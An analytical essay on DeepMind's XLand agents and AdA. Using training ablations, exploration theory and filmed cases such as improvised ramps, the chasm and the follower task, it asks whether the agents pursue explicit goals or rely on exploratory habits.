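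- Removing the selection of tasks led to a loss of about 65%.

Stooke and colleagues say that they removed task selection "whilst keeping other aspects constant", but it is unclear whether that agent also lacked the other two parts, so the three losses shouldn't be added up. They also kept training the fourth generation after the fifth had started. The fifth still did better for the same amount of training, so restarting with a teacher helped more than continuing to train the same agent.

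These scores, averaged over large sets of generated tasks, show what an agent needed to become competent, but an agent that scored 65% lower might have thrown slabs just as often. Only the drop in score with the simpler network is evidence about how an agent uses its goal. It suggests that a design built around the goal helps, although the agent without that design still received the goal as an input and kept much of its performance.

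### How AdA's training differed

AdA also learned from selected tasks and from a teacher, but its training in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* used no population-based training and no shaping rewards, which are artificial rewards meant to guide early learning. Self reward-play, which rewarded the 2021 agent for making its goal true and false in turn, was a shaping reward. AdA still tries out combinations of objects, so an agent can learn to experiment without self reward-play. This weakens the case that self reward-play caused the 2021 agent's behaviour, but it doesn't settle the question, because AdA also sees its reward and has several tries.

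AdA's tasks came from a pool generated in advance. The software kept an archive of those with the highest estimated regret, meaning the gap between the best possible agent's score and AdA's. Nobody knows the best possible score, so the Adaptive Agents Team estimated regret from signs such as errors in the network's predictions. AdA trained only on tasks from the archive, and a new task could replace the one with the lowest estimate. The estimate used only the last trial of an episode, which favoured tasks that AdA still hadn't mastered after the earlier trials.

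AdA's learning algorithm is model-based. Its model predicts rewards, values and action probabilities for the next four timesteps, or about half a second. The predicted values reflect reward further ahead, but the forecast is too short to cover all the steps of building a ramp. If AdA plans such sequences to get around obstacles, some other part of the network has to do it.

The team then varied parts of the setup, mostly with one random starting point per condition, since they had seen little variation between runs. Memory made a large difference. A plain recurrent network, which compresses the past into a state of fixed size, couldn't adapt in these tasks. Attention lets a network look back at stored moments, and adding it to the recurrent network recovered most of the performance of the best design, a Transformer-XL. An agent that can't recall which combination failed is bound to repeat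 it, whatever its goal, so repetition after failure can indicate poor memory.

Choosing tasks by regret worked better than only filtering out unsuitable tasks, and both worked much better than drawing tasks at random. The advantage of regret over filtering was greatest when the agent had many trials.

Networks of the same size also scored higher on test tasks after training on a larger pool of tasks. The smaller pool held 200 million tasks, made from 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games, and the larger held 25 billion, made from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. The difference in scores was greater for the larger network, which suggests that this network was overfitting to the smaller pool. The main single-player AdA trained on the larger pool for 100 billion steps. A trial lasts at least 75 steps, so even with a new task in every trial, AdA could have met at most about 1.3 billion tasks, or a twentieth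 of the pool. It can't have learned a separate answer for every task in the pool, but a moderate number of flexible habits would explain its success on new tasks as well as a general procedure would.

Larger networks also needed distillation from a teacher network. Without it, a network with 265 million Transformer parameters did worse than one with 23 million. After 4 billion steps of guidance from a teacher of the smaller size, the larger network did clearly better.

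The number of trials in training affected how long AdA kept improving. Agents trained with one to six trials didn't keep adapting past 13. When the team raised the training maximum to 24 trials and lengthened the memory, agents kept adapting over episodes of more than 30 minutes. More trials helped even with the old memory, but lengthening the memory alone didn't help. So an agent that stops improving after a dozen tries may still have the same goal but be unable to learn from further failures.

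### When exploring is the best policy

A policy that trains on many uncertain tasks has a reason to explore even if nobody rewards exploration. Suppose an agent has k trials left and knows a route that pays s in each, where full success pays 1. It has also seen a combination of objects that it has never tried. In a proportion q of the tasks that looked like this one, the combination works every time and pays 1. In the rest it pays nothing. If the agent tries the combination first, it expects to earn

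qk + (1 − q)(k − 1)s,

because it either repeats the success in every trial or loses one trial and goes back to the known route. Staying with the known route earns ks. Exploring is therefore better whenever

s < qk / (1 + q(k − 1)).

For a combination that works in one task out of five, the limits are as follows.

| Trials left | Try the combination if the known route pays less than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
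| 2 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.60 |
| 24 | 0.86 |

With one trial left, the agent should take the risk only if the known route is poor. With 24 left, it should give up a trial even when the known route is quite good, because it can use what it learns in the other 23. When a route is blocked, s is zero, so any combination with some chance of working is worth a try unless it does damage or uses up time that a better attempt needs.

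An agent is Bayes-optimal if it maximises expected reward, weighing each possibility by how common it was in training and by what the agent has seen since. Reinforcement learning over many tasks pushes a network with memory towards this behaviour, because policies that gather useful information earn more reward on average.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested how close networks come to this ideal on 14 small problems whose best solutions could be computed. Ten required predicting outcomes, such as the next toss of a biased coin, and four were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs. Each episode lasted 20 steps. The trained networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the Bayes-optimal agents.

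Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal states of the trained networks and the Bayes-optimal agents. They trained a second network to translate the states of one into the states of the other, then checked whether the translated states produced the same outputs. Translating from the trained network to the Bayes-optimal agent worked very well, but the reverse sometimes failed, probably because the trained networks stored more information than the task required. For example, an ideal coin predictor only has to count heads and tails, but a network may also store their order. In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had states that were easy to translate, so the match there is little evidence of what the networks learned in training.

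These problems are tiny next to XLand, and Mikulik and colleagues say their conclusion holds only if the network can express the best policy and training finds it. They expect that one or both conditions may fail in more complex tasks. AdA's failures on tasks that people can solve show that it falls short of the best policy on at least some tasks.

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.2 to choose actions in three-armed bandits and small grid mazes, with no bonus for exploring. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and an agent that knows the answer scores 1, the model reached 0.70 in bandits that stayed the same for an average of 30 episodes. It scored 0.04 when the payoffs changed after every episode, and about zero when its memory held only 32 tokens. They conclude that exploration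 disappears without recurring structure or memory. But when the payoffs change after every episode, nothing an agent learns is useful later, so even an agent that explored would score low.

Their most surprising result came from training the model only on the reward of the current episode. It did about as well as before in the bandits, although it was no longer rewarded for the later benefits of what it found out, but its score in the mazes fell from 0.67 to 0.41. Rentschler and Roberts attribute the bandit result to an effect that resembles Thompson sampling, which picks each option about as often as it is likely to be the best. The model's choices varied a lot when it had little evidence and became more consistent as it gathered more. They had also filled its memory with randomly generated experience before each test, so it never started without any experience. Even so, the result shows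 that exploration can look like a search for information when the model was not rewarded in training for gaining information.

In a bandit the aim never changes, so an ideal agent needs to store only each option's successes and failures and a fixed rule for choosing from them. It can explore perfectly without any internal state that represents the outcome, so good exploration does not prove that an agent represents a goal. However, good exploration does count against a crude habit of moving things at a constant rate, because the ideal agent responds to evidence and stops exploring once it has enough.

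In XLand the goal differs from task to task and is given to the agent as an input. An ideal explorer there would choose objects to test by whether they could help with the current goal, as the explicit-goal explanation predicts. A less than ideal explorer might have learned a simpler rule, such as trying whatever it hasn't yet tried until its goal is true. That rule would do well in most training tasks, though it would use the goal only to determine when to stop. The theory therefore implies that training favors goal-guided exploration but may not produce it, which fits the mixed view better than either pure one.

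Reckless exploration in an unfamiliar room can come from an agent's training tasks and objective, so it doesn't show that the agent lacks a goal. According to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known, and don't adjust their behaviour to account for their own lack of knowledge. If throwing objects was nearly always safe in training, such an agent would throw them in the new room too, until it had evidence that this did damage. The paper also describes changes to training that made agents sensitive to risk and to their own ignorance.

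### Broad training in other simulated worlds

DeepMind didn't release XLand, so other researchers built their own worlds to study similar questions. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) moved the idea to a flat grid, where an agent combines objects under hidden rules. Some rules are traps. Each object exists only once, so a wrong combination can use up an object the goal requires and leave the agent unable to reach the goal in that trial. The agent has to remember these rules and avoid triggering them after the next reset.

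Nikulin and colleagues trained a recurrent network on up to a million sets of rules and tested it on 4,096 tasks with 25 trials each. Its results were far from optimal, especially on the harder tasks. On the most varied set, it remained below the optimum even after a trillion steps, ten times as many as the main AdA agent took, though a step in a grid is much simpler. When they kept some types of goal out of training, the agent did much worse on those than on the types it had trained on, even with the least varied set of tasks.

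A huge amount of varied experience was therefore not enough by itself. This agrees with AdA's ablations, in which agents with a plain recurrent memory and agents trained on randomly drawn tasks both did badly. Unlike AdA, however, the agent in these experiments wasn't given its goal and had to work it out from reward. It may have done poorly on new types of goal because it couldn't discover what the goal was, in which case its results are weak evidence about agents that receive their goal as an input.

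In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) trained agents for 5 billion steps on randomly generated levels in a two-dimensional world of shapes, motors and thrusters. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. They tested the agents on 74 levels that people had designed. Without further training, the agents solved most of the small levels and some of the medium ones. On the large levels, they improved slowly and unevenly.

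Selecting tasks helped less reliably in Kinetix than in XLand. In preliminary tests, regret-based selection, which had worked for AdA, did no better than choosing levels at random. Matthews and colleagues instead chose levels by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always or never succeeds. Like the three XLand tests, this rule removes hopeless tasks, so Kinetix agents also had little chance to learn when to stop trying.

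In one experiment, Matthews and colleagues made the goal impossible to reach by fixing the blue shape at the top of the level, at a random horizontal position, and giving the agent a machine that couldn't get up there. The best the agent could do was wait directly underneath. With a simple car or a thruster-driven machine, its position closely tracked the target's. The correlation was weaker with a snake-like machine. Across 2,000 randomly built machines, it was weaker than with the hand-designed ones but still positive. The agent clearly took account of where the target was, but its training had included a small reward for every reduction in distance, so a habit of moving closer would produce the same result.

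A level called Car-Ramp is harder to explain in that way. The car has to drive away from the target first, losing some of the distance reward, to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on this level never reached the target in a billion steps. The agent with broad training, which had never seen the level, succeeded in about 5% of attempts, and after a little further training it succeeded reliably. Broad training had evidently taught it ways of driving that direct training never found, and it sometimes used them even when they reduced the immediate reward. But with a success rate of only 5%, the run-up could have been an accident of how it drives. Matthews and colleagues also stress that broad training beat direct training in this way on only two of the 74 levels. To tell a deliberate run-up from an accidental one, a researcher could close the gap and see whether the car still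 backed away.

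## Improvised tools and failures in the 2021 XLand agents

The 2021 agents did well on tasks they had not trained on. Stooke and colleagues ran the final agent on 11,746 held-out test tasks, and it earned reward in 95% of them. A single rewarded timestep was enough for a task to count, but in at least half of the games the agent scored 112% or more of what the best mixture of trained agents had achieved.

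The remaining 5%, which Stooke and colleagues call impossible even for a person, were mostly tasks that required the agent to put an opponent on a particular floor or make a co-player hold an object. One other task combined two relations that together required a co-player to be on a certain floor. In another, a rare physics bug had put the object outside the area players can reach. However, Stooke and colleagues report no trials with people, and whether a task that requires something of a co-player is impossible depends partly on that co-player. In another of their games, agents push a rival away from the top of a hill, so one player can sometimes move another.

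The generated tasks reveal little about blocked routes, because the generator built connected worlds in which the agent could nearly always walk to what it needed. The researchers' 42 handwritten tasks are more informative. The final agent averaged 585 timesteps of reward on them, at least 65% of the best possible score.

### The world without a ramp

In the best-known of these tasks, a purple pyramid sits on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it. The agent first moved around a red block, apparently looking for a way up, and then started throwing objects around. Around five seconds into the run, a slab it had thrown came to rest partly on the upper floor, and the agent used its freeze gadget to hold the slab there. A moment later, the agent could see the pyramid, with the slab sloping up towards it, and the network's prediction of future reward rose sharply. The agent then walked up the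 slab and reached the pyramid.

Five seconds is about 37 timesteps, so the agent can't have made many throws before the slab landed. It also had to climb before the five-second freeze wore off.

Stooke and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the throwing. The agent may have been looking for a ramp hidden under the objects, or it may have had a general habit of stirring up its surroundings when it didn't know what to do. They don't choose between them, but the order of events gives some reason to doubt that either explanation is complete.

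A search for a hidden ramp fits the start of the run well, since an agent that has found no ramp in the open might reasonably look underneath things. But it should then pay attention to the floor it has uncovered and lose interest in whatever it has moved out of the way. This agent instead stayed interested in the slab it had moved. It would have had no reason to freeze the slab if it had taken it for one of XLand's ramps, which never move. This counts against the objection that the sloping slab looked like a ramp and so, from the agent's point of view, the search had succeeded.

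The habit of stirring things up explains why the agent threw various objects and why the useful landing looks like luck. It doesn't explain the freezing, which keeps an object where it is. Better prospects can't have switched the habit off either, because in Stooke and colleagues' account the predicted reward rose after the agent froze the slab. So the exploratory-heuristic explanation still has to assume an extra habit of using the gadget. Perhaps the agent often freezes whatever is in front of it, and so would sometimes freeze a useful slab by accident. Counting how often it freezes objects that have landed in useless places would test this, but Stooke and colleagues don't report such a count.

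The late rise in predicted reward also fits poorly with the explicit-goal explanation. If the agent froze the slab because it recognised a way up to the pyramid, we might expect the prediction to rise as soon as the slab landed. The rise may have come later because the pyramid wasn't in view yet, or because the prediction reflected the chance that the slab would slip. The written account also isn't precise enough to establish the order of events to within a fraction of a second.

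The mixed view seems to fit this run best. The throwing looks like a fallback for when no familiar route is available, while the freezing and the climb are consistent with the goal of reaching the pyramid. But this argument depends mostly on the freezing, and a single instance could be an accident.

### Could slabs have become ramps during training?

The agent had never trained in a world with an inaccessible floor, but it may still have climbed slabs before. Stooke and colleagues' appendices describe how the software placed tiles and objects, but not whether a thrown slab ever came to rest against a higher floor in training.

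Even a very rare kind of landing by a thrown slab probably happened many times during training. Each evaluation world contained one object of each combination of colour and shape, including three slabs, and the training worlds came from a similar process. The worlds had floors at several heights, and the agents could pick objects up and throw them. DeepMind reports that each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps, or about 220 million two-minute runs.

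A leaning slab could also have been useful in worlds that had a proper ramp. If the ramp was on the far side of a block, climbing the slab would have saved the walk around. Because of the discount factor, saving nine seconds would have roughly doubled the value of the agent's position, so reinforcement learning would have made climbing leaning slabs more likely. This is an inference from how the environment works, and nobody on the team claims to have observed it. If it is right, the agent may have known how to use a leaning slab before it entered the world without a ramp, and the new part may have been having to produce one.

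A detail of the training method makes it more likely that the throwing was a habit too. From the second generation on, each agent spent its first 4 billion steps learning partly from its teacher, but it copied the teacher only at timesteps when it had not just received reward. Stooke and colleagues did this to help the agent explore. As a result, each generation most directly passed on its behaviour in situations without reward, such as being below a ledge with no ramp. The copying ended early in each generation's training, though, so the agent would keep the habit only if it remained useful, or at least reduced its reward very little.

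### What the recordings can show

How often the agent gets up to the pyramid matters more than the fact that it once did. Stooke and colleagues publish no success rates for the tasks that need tools. Their appendix records only whether the agent ever earned reward in each hand-written task, and the answer appears to be yes for 36 of the 42. These are the results for tasks in which an obvious means is missing or ruled out:

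| Task | What stands in the way | Any reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool Use Climb 1 | The target is on a higher floor that the agent can reach only by using objects | No |
| Tool Use Gap 1 | There is a gap in the floor before the target | Yes |
| Tool Use Gap 2 | The gap is bigger | No |
| Find Cube With Teaser | The agent can see the cube but has no direct path to it | No |
| Navigation With Teaser | Similar, but the target is a floor | Yes |
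| Stop Rolling, three versions | The agent must keep a sphere off the bottom floor without holding it | Yes |
| Make Follow, easy and hard | The agent must get a co-player onto a certain floor | No |
| Sheep Herder | The agent must get a co-player to stand near certain objects | No |

The entries for the tool tasks are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The climbing task sounds like the world without a ramp, where the agent was filmed succeeding. The main text also describes tasks with gaps as failures, yet the agent seems to have earned reward in the one with the smaller gap. Perhaps the filmed world was different, the entries came from only a few runs, or some of them are mistakes. The agent may also have earned the reward at the smaller gap without building anything, since a single timestep within a metre of the target counts.

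DeepMind published three more clips in which the agent uses objects in different ways to reach the same purple pyramid. This variety is evidence against a fixed habit of leaning slabs on ledges, which should look much the same each time. It is weaker evidence against undirected throwing, which would also succeed in different ways depending on where the objects landed.

The number of clips doesn't show how often the behaviours occur unless the number of attempts is also known. For example, suppose an agent reaches the pyramid quickly in one run out of 50. A team that records 100 runs has an 87% chance of capturing at least one quick success, and will capture two on average. Viewers who see only those two runs will think the agent is much more skilful than it is. DeepMind says the behaviours occur consistently, which suggests they were more common than this, but gives no figure.

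The choice of tasks also affects how purposeful the agents look. *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, points out that people wrote the goals in the show reel and based them on games people understand, whereas the training goals were randomly generated. A viewer who understands the goal can easily read a plan into the agent's movements, but might see only an agent moving cubes around if the goal were a random combination of three relations.

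The clip of the missing ramp shows that the agent climbed up at least once. It also shows the order of events, which a score would leave out. One clip can't show how often the agent throws things when there is nothing to gain, or what it does in runs where no slab lands in a usable position.

Stooke and colleagues did collect such figures for another behaviour. They built a game in which an agent could put either of two equally distant spheres on an orange floor, while the other player wanted one of them on a grey floor. They took 13 versions of the agent from successive stages of training and ran every pairing 1,000 times. Agents with more training more often chose the sphere that the other player didn't want, although this didn't generally earn them more reward in that game. Training had apparently given them a general tendency to avoid conflict, which affected how they pursued their goal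 even when it didn't help. A similar count for slabs, with and without a ledge to climb, would have been much more informative than further clips.

### Three cubes in an open room

In a second filmed case, the obstacle was working out how to arrange the objects. The agent was in a large open room with only three cubes within reach. It had to put the black and yellow cubes near the purple one while keeping them apart from each other. One solution is to line up the cubes with the purple one in the middle.

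The agent first brought the cubes together. After about ten seconds it looked at the result, in which black and yellow were too close, and moved the cubes again. It repeated this for several dozen seconds. At around 50 seconds it happened on an arrangement that satisfied the goal, looked it over and stopped.

Pushing the cubes together doesn't solve the puzzle. XLand measures nearness roughly from surface to surface, so if the purple cube is less than a metre wide, a tightly packed row leaves black and yellow within a metre of each other. The agent has to leave gaps. Only one of the eight possible true-false combinations of the three relations earns reward, and Stooke and colleagues point out that the share of physical arrangements that earn reward is far smaller than one in eight.

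A rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose the cubes are half a metre wide, the room is ten metres square, and the black and yellow cubes land at random points. Each would land near the purple cube about 7% of the time, and all three relations would be right about once in 500 attempts. An agent that rearranged the cubes every four seconds would have a 2% or 3% chance of succeeding within 50 seconds. If it always dropped both cubes somewhere near the purple one, about two in five attempts would succeed, so it would usually need only a few.

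The agent in the recording brought the cubes together from the start, as two of the three relations required, so it clearly wasn't scattering them at random. But it seems to have been slow for an agent that understood how the third relation constrained the layout. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent experiments when it can't work out the answer. Its choice of objects doesn't help decide between the explanations, since all three cubes were in the goal and there was nothing else to pick up.

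The agent had no reward signal, so it had to recognise the right arrangement from the image in order to stop there. When it stopped, its predicted reward and internal activity still didn't resemble those of an agent that had settled after succeeding. If the reshuffling had been a habit that runs whenever the agent expects little reward, it should have continued. The agent seems to have responded to the arrangement itself. But a habit of leaving things alone once the goal is true would produce the same behaviour, so this result rules out only the simplest version of the exploratory-heuristic explanation.

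### A sphere on a slope

In the Stop Rolling tasks, a purple sphere starts at the top of a slope. The agent earns reward while the sphere is off the bottom floor, but not while holding it, so the agent can't rely on the most obvious way of controlling an object.

The best fourth-generation agent lifted the sphere and let it drop, earning reward for the short time it was in the air. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere back up the slope and blocked the way down with its body. It often trapped the sphere against the wall with its body, then earned reward for the rest of the run without moving.

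Both agents satisfied the goal as written. The later one found a lasting way to do so, and when the sphere rolled back, it intervened again, as one would expect of an agent that tracks an outcome. However, once the sphere is trapped, the agent only has to stand still, so it may have reached that position partly by luck and stayed there because its goal was satisfied. Someone could test this by knocking the sphere loose and watching whether the agent returns it to the wall or starts throwing it again.

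The fifth-generation agent was less resourceful in a game based on rock, paper, scissors. Players earn reward for holding a sphere unless the opponent holds one that beats it. The co-player always wanted the yellow sphere. The agent could have earned reward without a struggle by picking up the purple one, but it stole the yellow sphere and tried to keep it. Its stealing depended on what the opponent held and often worked. But taking objects from a rival is probably useful in many competitive games, and the agent did so here even though it had an easier option.

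### The chasm

The agents' methods failed in one group of tasks, where the target was on the other side of a chasm and the agent had to build a ramp across. The agents fell into the chasm, which had no way out, and stayed there until the run ended.

During training, the agents could escape from anywhere, and an agent that stepped off a ledge lost at most the time it took to walk back up. Stooke and colleagues conclude that the agents assume they cannot get trapped. "Assume" may suggest too much, since the network need not contain any belief about traps. Training gave the agents no reason to avoid falling.

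Even an agent with the goal of reaching the target would step off the edge if it mistakenly expected to be able to climb out on the other side, so falling in doesn't show that the agent had no goal, either. The failure does show that the agent didn't check whether the chasm had an exit, or couldn't tell. An agent that planned its route in advance might have noticed that the far side had no ramp.

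This helps to explain the success in the world without a ramp. Both tasks required the agent to get near an object by building something. Below the ledge, the agent could quickly try again after a bad throw, but at the chasm, the first wrong step ended the attempt. The results are what one would expect if the agents depended on trial and error, which can work at the ledge but not at the chasm. The agents also could not learn from the fall, since they started the next run without any memory of it.

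### Several ramps

The agent failed at the hand-written tasks with more than one inaccessible floor, where it had to build a ramp, climb it and build another.

Part of the reason may be that the chances of getting up each ledge multiply. If an agent has a one in three chance of getting up a single ledge during a run, and each attempt is independent, it has a one in nine chance of getting up two and a one in 27 chance of getting up three, so some runs would still succeed if there were enough of them. If the chance for a single ledge is one in 20, getting up two takes 400 runs on average, and it would be unsurprising if no run succeeded. Stooke and colleagues report neither the success rate for one ramp nor the number of runs, so it's unclear how much this failure adds.

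The second ramp can also require foresight. If the slabs are all on the ground, the agent has to get one up to the middle floor before it can continue. It earns no reward for standing on the middle floor, so reward wouldn't guide it to do this. An agent that relied on slabs landing well by chance would reach the middle floor with nothing to build with. The failure is therefore equally consistent with an agent that can recognise and use a ramp when one appears but can't plan a series of them, and with one that has such a plan but is too clumsy to carry it out within two minutes.

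### The follower

The most revealing failure required no tool or difficult movement. The agent's goal was to have another player on a particular floor, and the other player was a policy that followed the agent. The agent only had to walk onto that floor and let the other player follow, but it never earned any reward.

The agent couldn't see the other player's goal, so it would have had to discover by experiment that the player was following it, for example by walking away and watching what happened. Stooke and colleagues write that it doesn't do this, and they attribute the failure to a lack of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others want or believe. They may be right, but simpler learning would have been enough, since the agent could have noticed that the other player always came closer without knowing what it wanted.

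The failure counts against the view that the agent disturbs its surroundings whenever it doesn't know what to do. If that were true in general, it would have moved around a lot in this task too, and might have led its follower across the right floor by chance. The agent seems to experiment only with objects, probably because most tasks that require moving an opponent to a floor were left out of training when the agent did no better on them than random actions. Training regularly rewarded the agent for moving objects, but probably not for leading other players around.

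This result is also hard to explain by an explicit goal. An agent that chooses its means by asking what would bring about the outcome should consider the other player's movements as well as the positions of cubes. The agent may have known too little about followers to predict them, just as it knew too little about chasms. But a first mistake here did no harm, unlike at the chasm, and the agent had two minutes to find out. It was able to experiment, and experimenting would have served its goal, but it did not do so in a kind of situation that had seldom led to reward in training.

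Stooke and colleagues report other behaviours that point in the same direction. Agents seek out other players to see what those players are doing, whatever the agents' own goal is. They also tag anyone holding an object relevant to their goal, whatever that player intends to do with it. Here the goal determines which players they tag, but the response stays the same.

### Thirty minutes of further training

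Stooke and colleagues also tested how quickly the agent could learn such tasks if its weights could change. They fine-tuned it by continuing its training for 100 million steps on each of a selection of hand-written tasks, without population-based training or task selection. This took about 30 minutes of computing time, equivalent to some 111,000 runs, or five months of continuous play, in the simulated world.

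Stooke and colleagues compared the results with 900 timesteps of reward, the most that any run could produce. This is a loose upper bound, because even a perfect agent needs time to reach its goal. Fine-tuning raised the agent's score on these tasks from 39% of the bound to 77%. A network trained from scratch for the same 100 million steps scored 9% and earned nothing on most of the tasks. They also report an average improvement of 340%, much more than the rough doubling from 39% to 77%, presumably because tasks with very low initial scores produce very large percentage increases.

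After fine-tuning on the easier of the follower tasks, the agent consistently led the other player to the target floor. It therefore either already had the walking and navigation skills it needed or could learn them easily, which suggests that it failed the original test because it didn't discover the method. It may not have learned to think about what the other player wanted, since in a single task with a fixed target it could have learned simply to walk to that floor and wait. Testing the fine-tuned agent with a co-player that runs away would help to distinguish these explanations, because an agent that had learned only to walk to the floor would still go and wait there.

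## Repeated tries under hidden rules: the Adaptive Agent

AdA remembers its earlier tries, unlike the 2021 agents, so researchers can see whether it repeats, adjusts or abandons a method that has just failed.

### The tests and the scores

The Adaptive Agents Team tested AdA on the 1,000 generated tasks and the 30 single-player probes in separate episodes of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 trials. The team counted only the reward from the last trial, so experimenting in earlier trials did not lower AdA's score.

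The maximum reward varies from task to task, so the team divided AdA's reward by that of a reference agent, an earlier copy of AdA fine-tuned on the test tasks until it stopped improving. A score of 1 means that AdA did as well after a few tries as the reference agent did after fine-tuning had adapted its weights to the tasks. Scores can exceed 1, and they mean little on tasks that even the reference agent can't solve.

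Single runs vary a lot because AdA's choices are partly random and it starts each trial facing a random direction. The team averaged 50 repetitions for each task and number of trials, which cut the largest standard deviation from 0.43 to 0.06.

According to the conference version of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, AdA earned some reward on 88% of the generated test tasks in the first trial. It scored above 0.8 on 40% of the tasks in that trial and on 72% after 13 trials. The score at the 20th percentile, which four tasks in five reach or exceed, rose from 0.04 to 0.61. AdA improved with more trials on over 80% of the tasks, and the largest gain came between the first trial and the second. Learning to use several trials didn't make AdA worse at the first one, since an agent trained only on single trials did no better there.

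AdA's inputs include the number of trials left, so it could take more risks in the first of eight trials than when it has only one, but its first-trial scores were almost identical in the two cases. The team suggests that this may be the best policy for these tasks or a flaw in the training. A likely reason is discounting, which multiplies the value of a reward by 0.99 for each timestep of delay. At that rate, a reward one trial later counts for 47% of an immediate one if trials last 10 seconds, and for only 5% if they last 40. The comparison would also miss any extra exploration on tasks where AdA had no other way to earn reward, because experimenting there doesn't lower its score. Still, the scores give no evidence that AdA adjusts its exploration to the time it has left.

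### The comparison with people

The Adaptive Agents Team also had 100 people play the 30 probes, after 23 practice tasks that taught them the controls and the physics. Because people remember earlier episodes, each player attempted each probe only once, in an episode of 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 trials. This gave about 19 results for each combination of probe and episode length. The players saw a sharper image than AdA and had unlimited time before each trial to read the goal and any visible rules.

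Median scores rose with more trials for both AdA and the players. On most probes, AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the players', especially over the first few trials. But the players connected to the simulation over a network, and some reported lag, which may have lowered their scores.

To allow for this, the team rescaled the two curves so that each ran from its own lowest score to its own highest. AdA's curve then lay above the human one. Rescaling removes differences in how well AdA and the players did and leaves only how soon each came close to their own best. Suppose one group of players improves from 0.1 to 0.2 in two trials and then stops, while another improves steadily from 0.2 to 0.9 over eight. After rescaling, the first group would look like the faster learners. The rescaled result therefore supports only a fairly narrow claim about pace.

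Lag probably did the most harm in tasks that need fine control. In Small Workstation, eight objects stand on a tall plateau, and a careless touch can send one over the edge. The player has to trigger five rules, some more than once, to make the goal object. With all the rules visible, AdA solved this task and people didn't. Lag can't explain the opposite result in Spacer Tool, which people solved and AdA didn't.

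Similar learning curves are also weak evidence that the learners work in similar ways. The human players knew what they were trying to achieve, but any method that discards failed attempts about as fast as they did would produce a similar curve, even if no goal guided its choice of the next attempt.

### From a dead end to a black cube

In the probe Wrong Pair Disappears, the goal is to hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. Two hidden rules apply. When a particular pair of objects touches, both vanish and a black cube appears. When one of those objects touches a certain third object, both vanish and nothing replaces them, so an object the agent needs is gone until the next trial. The world also has ledges that the agent can drop from but can't climb back onto, and much of the world is out of view.

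In one example episode of 20-second trials, AdA brought the wrong pair of objects together in the first trial and scored 0. In the second it found the right pair and scored 13. In the third it collected the same objects more efficiently and scored 16. In episodes of eight trials, its average reward in the last trial was close to that of the fine-tuned agent.

AdA starts each trial facing a random direction, so repeating its movements from the second trial would have taken it somewhere else in the third. It must have remembered something about the objects or their places. That rules out the crudest kind of habit, repeating a fixed series of movements, but it doesn't show that AdA worked out what to do from the goal.

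The training tasks had also prepared AdA for this problem. The generator added dead-end rules to discourage the agent from triggering every rule it could. When AdA avoids a pair of objects that vanished last time, it could therefore be following a habit learned over many similar tasks. This probe is much closer to training than the 2021 world without a ramp was.

On the website for *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the team cautions that its full recordings show common patterns but don't represent every episode. The team also deliberately included videos of tasks that AdA can't solve or barely improves at. The recordings are therefore more informative than the 2021 clips, but they still don't show how often AdA repeats a dead end.

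The four Same Signature probes test more cleanly whether AdA responds to what it discovers. They have the same world, objects, goal and number of hidden rules, so they look identical at first. In one, the agent has to bring together two objects of the same colour. In another, it has to trigger all three rules, and in a third, two of the rules are dead ends. In the last, it has to destroy a black sphere before making the yellow cube that the goal requires, because otherwise the sphere and cube both vanish as soon as nothing blocks the line between them. If AdA's behaviour differs systematically between these tasks, the difference must be a response to events in the episode.

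### Three spheres and a simple rule

Another probe, 3 Spheres Jumbled, is simple enough that we can calculate how well different kinds of agent would do. Only one of the three spheres creates the object that the goal requires when the agent holds it, and the agent has 10 seconds, which is enough time to reach only one sphere. In the first trial it doesn't know which sphere is correct, so it succeeds with probability 1/3.

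In the second trial, an agent that remembers its failures either returns to the right sphere or, if it failed before, picks one of the other two. Its chance of success is

1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

By the third trial it has either found the right sphere or ruled out the other two, so it is certain to succeed. An agent that chooses at random has a 1/3 chance on every trial.

A planner would eliminate the spheres this way, but so would an agent with no plan that simply repeated what worked and changed what failed. This agent does exactly as well as the planner if it remembers every failure, and slightly worse if it remembers only the latest one.

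| Method | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random every time | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Repeat a success, otherwise choose at random | 33% | 56% | 70% | 87% |
| Repeat a success, avoid only the latest failure | 33% | 67% | 83% | 96% |
| Repeat a success, avoid every earlier failure | 33% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Plan from everything learned so far | 33% | 67% | 100% | 100% |

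Fifty repetitions are enough to detect a poor memory. An agent that avoids only its latest failure would succeed in the third trial of all 50 repetitions about once in 9,000 such tests. But no number of repetitions could distinguish the planner from an agent that follows the simple rule and remembers all its failures, because the two make the same choices with the same probabilities.

Since AdA can see its reward, it could follow the rule without recognising its goal. Another probe, Two Doors, has the same limitation. The goal object is behind one of two large objects at opposite ends of the world, and the agent has time to check only one per trial. The planner and the simple rule both succeed half the time in the first trial and every time in the second.

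### Is the exploration hypothesis-driven?

The Adaptive Agents Team describes AdA's early trials as "structured hypothesis-driven exploration". The evidence supports this description if it means only that AdA's next attempt depends on what happened in earlier ones. An agent that kept combining objects at random would not improve so much from one trial to the next. The team also found that agents trained on longer episodes used knowledge from many earlier trials, not just the latest one.

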